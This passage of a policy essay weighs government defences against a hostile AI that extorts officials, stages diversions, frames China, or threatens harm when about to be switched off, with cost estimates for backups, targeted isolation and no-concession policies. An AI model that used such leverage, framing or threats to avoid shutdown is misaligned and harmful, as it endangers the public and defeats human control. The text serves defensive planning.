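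RAND consulted 24 American experts in early 2025, and its *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded from their answers that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

### Preparations that make an attack less useful

Quickly identifying the attacker would be the most effective way to counter a diversion, because the AI would have less time to finish its other action and less chance of getting someone else blamed. Investigators would need AI companies' records and people who can interpret them, most of whom work for those companies. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government auditors inside the companies, interviewing employees regularly and running a hotline staffed by experts. The companies would have to share trade secrets and possibly users' private data. Officials in a hurry might also believe false evidence that they would have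 rejected a week later.

Attribution can help or hurt an AI that is extorting officials. If investigators confirm that a demand came from the real attacker, officials have more reason to pay. This helps the AI unless officials also learn from the investigation which computers to switch off.

Backups help against all three uses. They reduce the harm an extortionist can threaten, let staff return to their normal work sooner after a diversion, and keep defenders working during an attack meant to disable them. If a backup payment system would halve the $10 billion cost of an outage, the most that officials should concede to prevent one falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

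Backup equipment is hard to fund because people hope never to use it. Suppose a backup costs $500 million a year and would prevent $5 billion in losses from a disruption. If the chance of an AI causing such a disruption is 5 percent a year, the backup saves an average of $250 million a year, so it isn't worth buying for that purpose alone. If criminals and ordinary faults add another 10 percentage points, it saves an average of $750 million a year and is worth buying. Governments can therefore justify spending on backups without believing that an AI takeover is likely.

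Researchers disagree about how well infrastructure could withstand a far more capable AI. In RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers RAND too optimistic, and notes that safeguards that could stop such an AI would also stop a rogue state or a company from taking over with AI. Backups can be useful even if they fall short of that standard, since shortening an outage from three days to one leaves an attacker much less time.

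Some responses make sense whoever is responsible for the disruption. The Robot Insurgency players listed strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. If officials begin with these steps, an AI gains less by framing China. Officials need to agree beforehand on what should trigger each step, and to practise carrying the steps out.

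The main risk is shutting down harmless systems. Suppose that isolating a large data centre for a week costs its customers $1 billion, while leaving a hostile AI running there would cost $20 billion. If isolation would certainly stop the AI, it is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 5 percent chance that the AI is hostile. But if only one alarm in 200 is genuine, acting on all 200 costs $200 billion and prevents a loss of $20 billion.

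Suppose instead that officials could isolate only the suspect system, for $50 million. The threshold would fall to 0.25 percent, and acting on all 200 alarms would cost $10 billion, less than the loss it would prevent. This is a strong argument for developing the targeted shutdowns that the RAND players lacked. Isolating a system could also cause harm beyond the financial cost, since a hospital might depend on it, and players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights.

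False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry that vague definitions of losing control of an AI will encourage people to raise false alarms. They propose judging incidents by severity and difficulty of stopping them, which would let officials reserve the most expensive responses for the worst cases. An AI might still exploit a predictable response, for instance by staging a suspicious incident at a data centre that its opponents rely on.

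Governments could also decide in advance what they would never concede. In the payment example, granting a one-week delay had an expected cost of $4 billion, against $5 billion for refusing. Always refusing therefore costs an average of $1 billion more per threat, but it costs less overall if it deters more than a fifth of the threats that a flexible government would receive.

Nobody knows whether a policy of refusing all concessions would deter many threats. An AI about to be switched off might make its threat anyway, and if it threatened mass death, it might reasonably doubt that ministers would keep to the policy. A more believable policy would allow short delays that officials could end at any time, but rule out concessions they could not reverse, such as removing an off-switch or letting the AI build its own factories.

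The policy would have to cover companies too, because an AI can get money more easily from a company than from a government. Governments could require companies to report every demand and forbid them to pay in secret. This would hurt some companies, which would have to risk disruptions they could have paid to avoid so that others received fewer threats.
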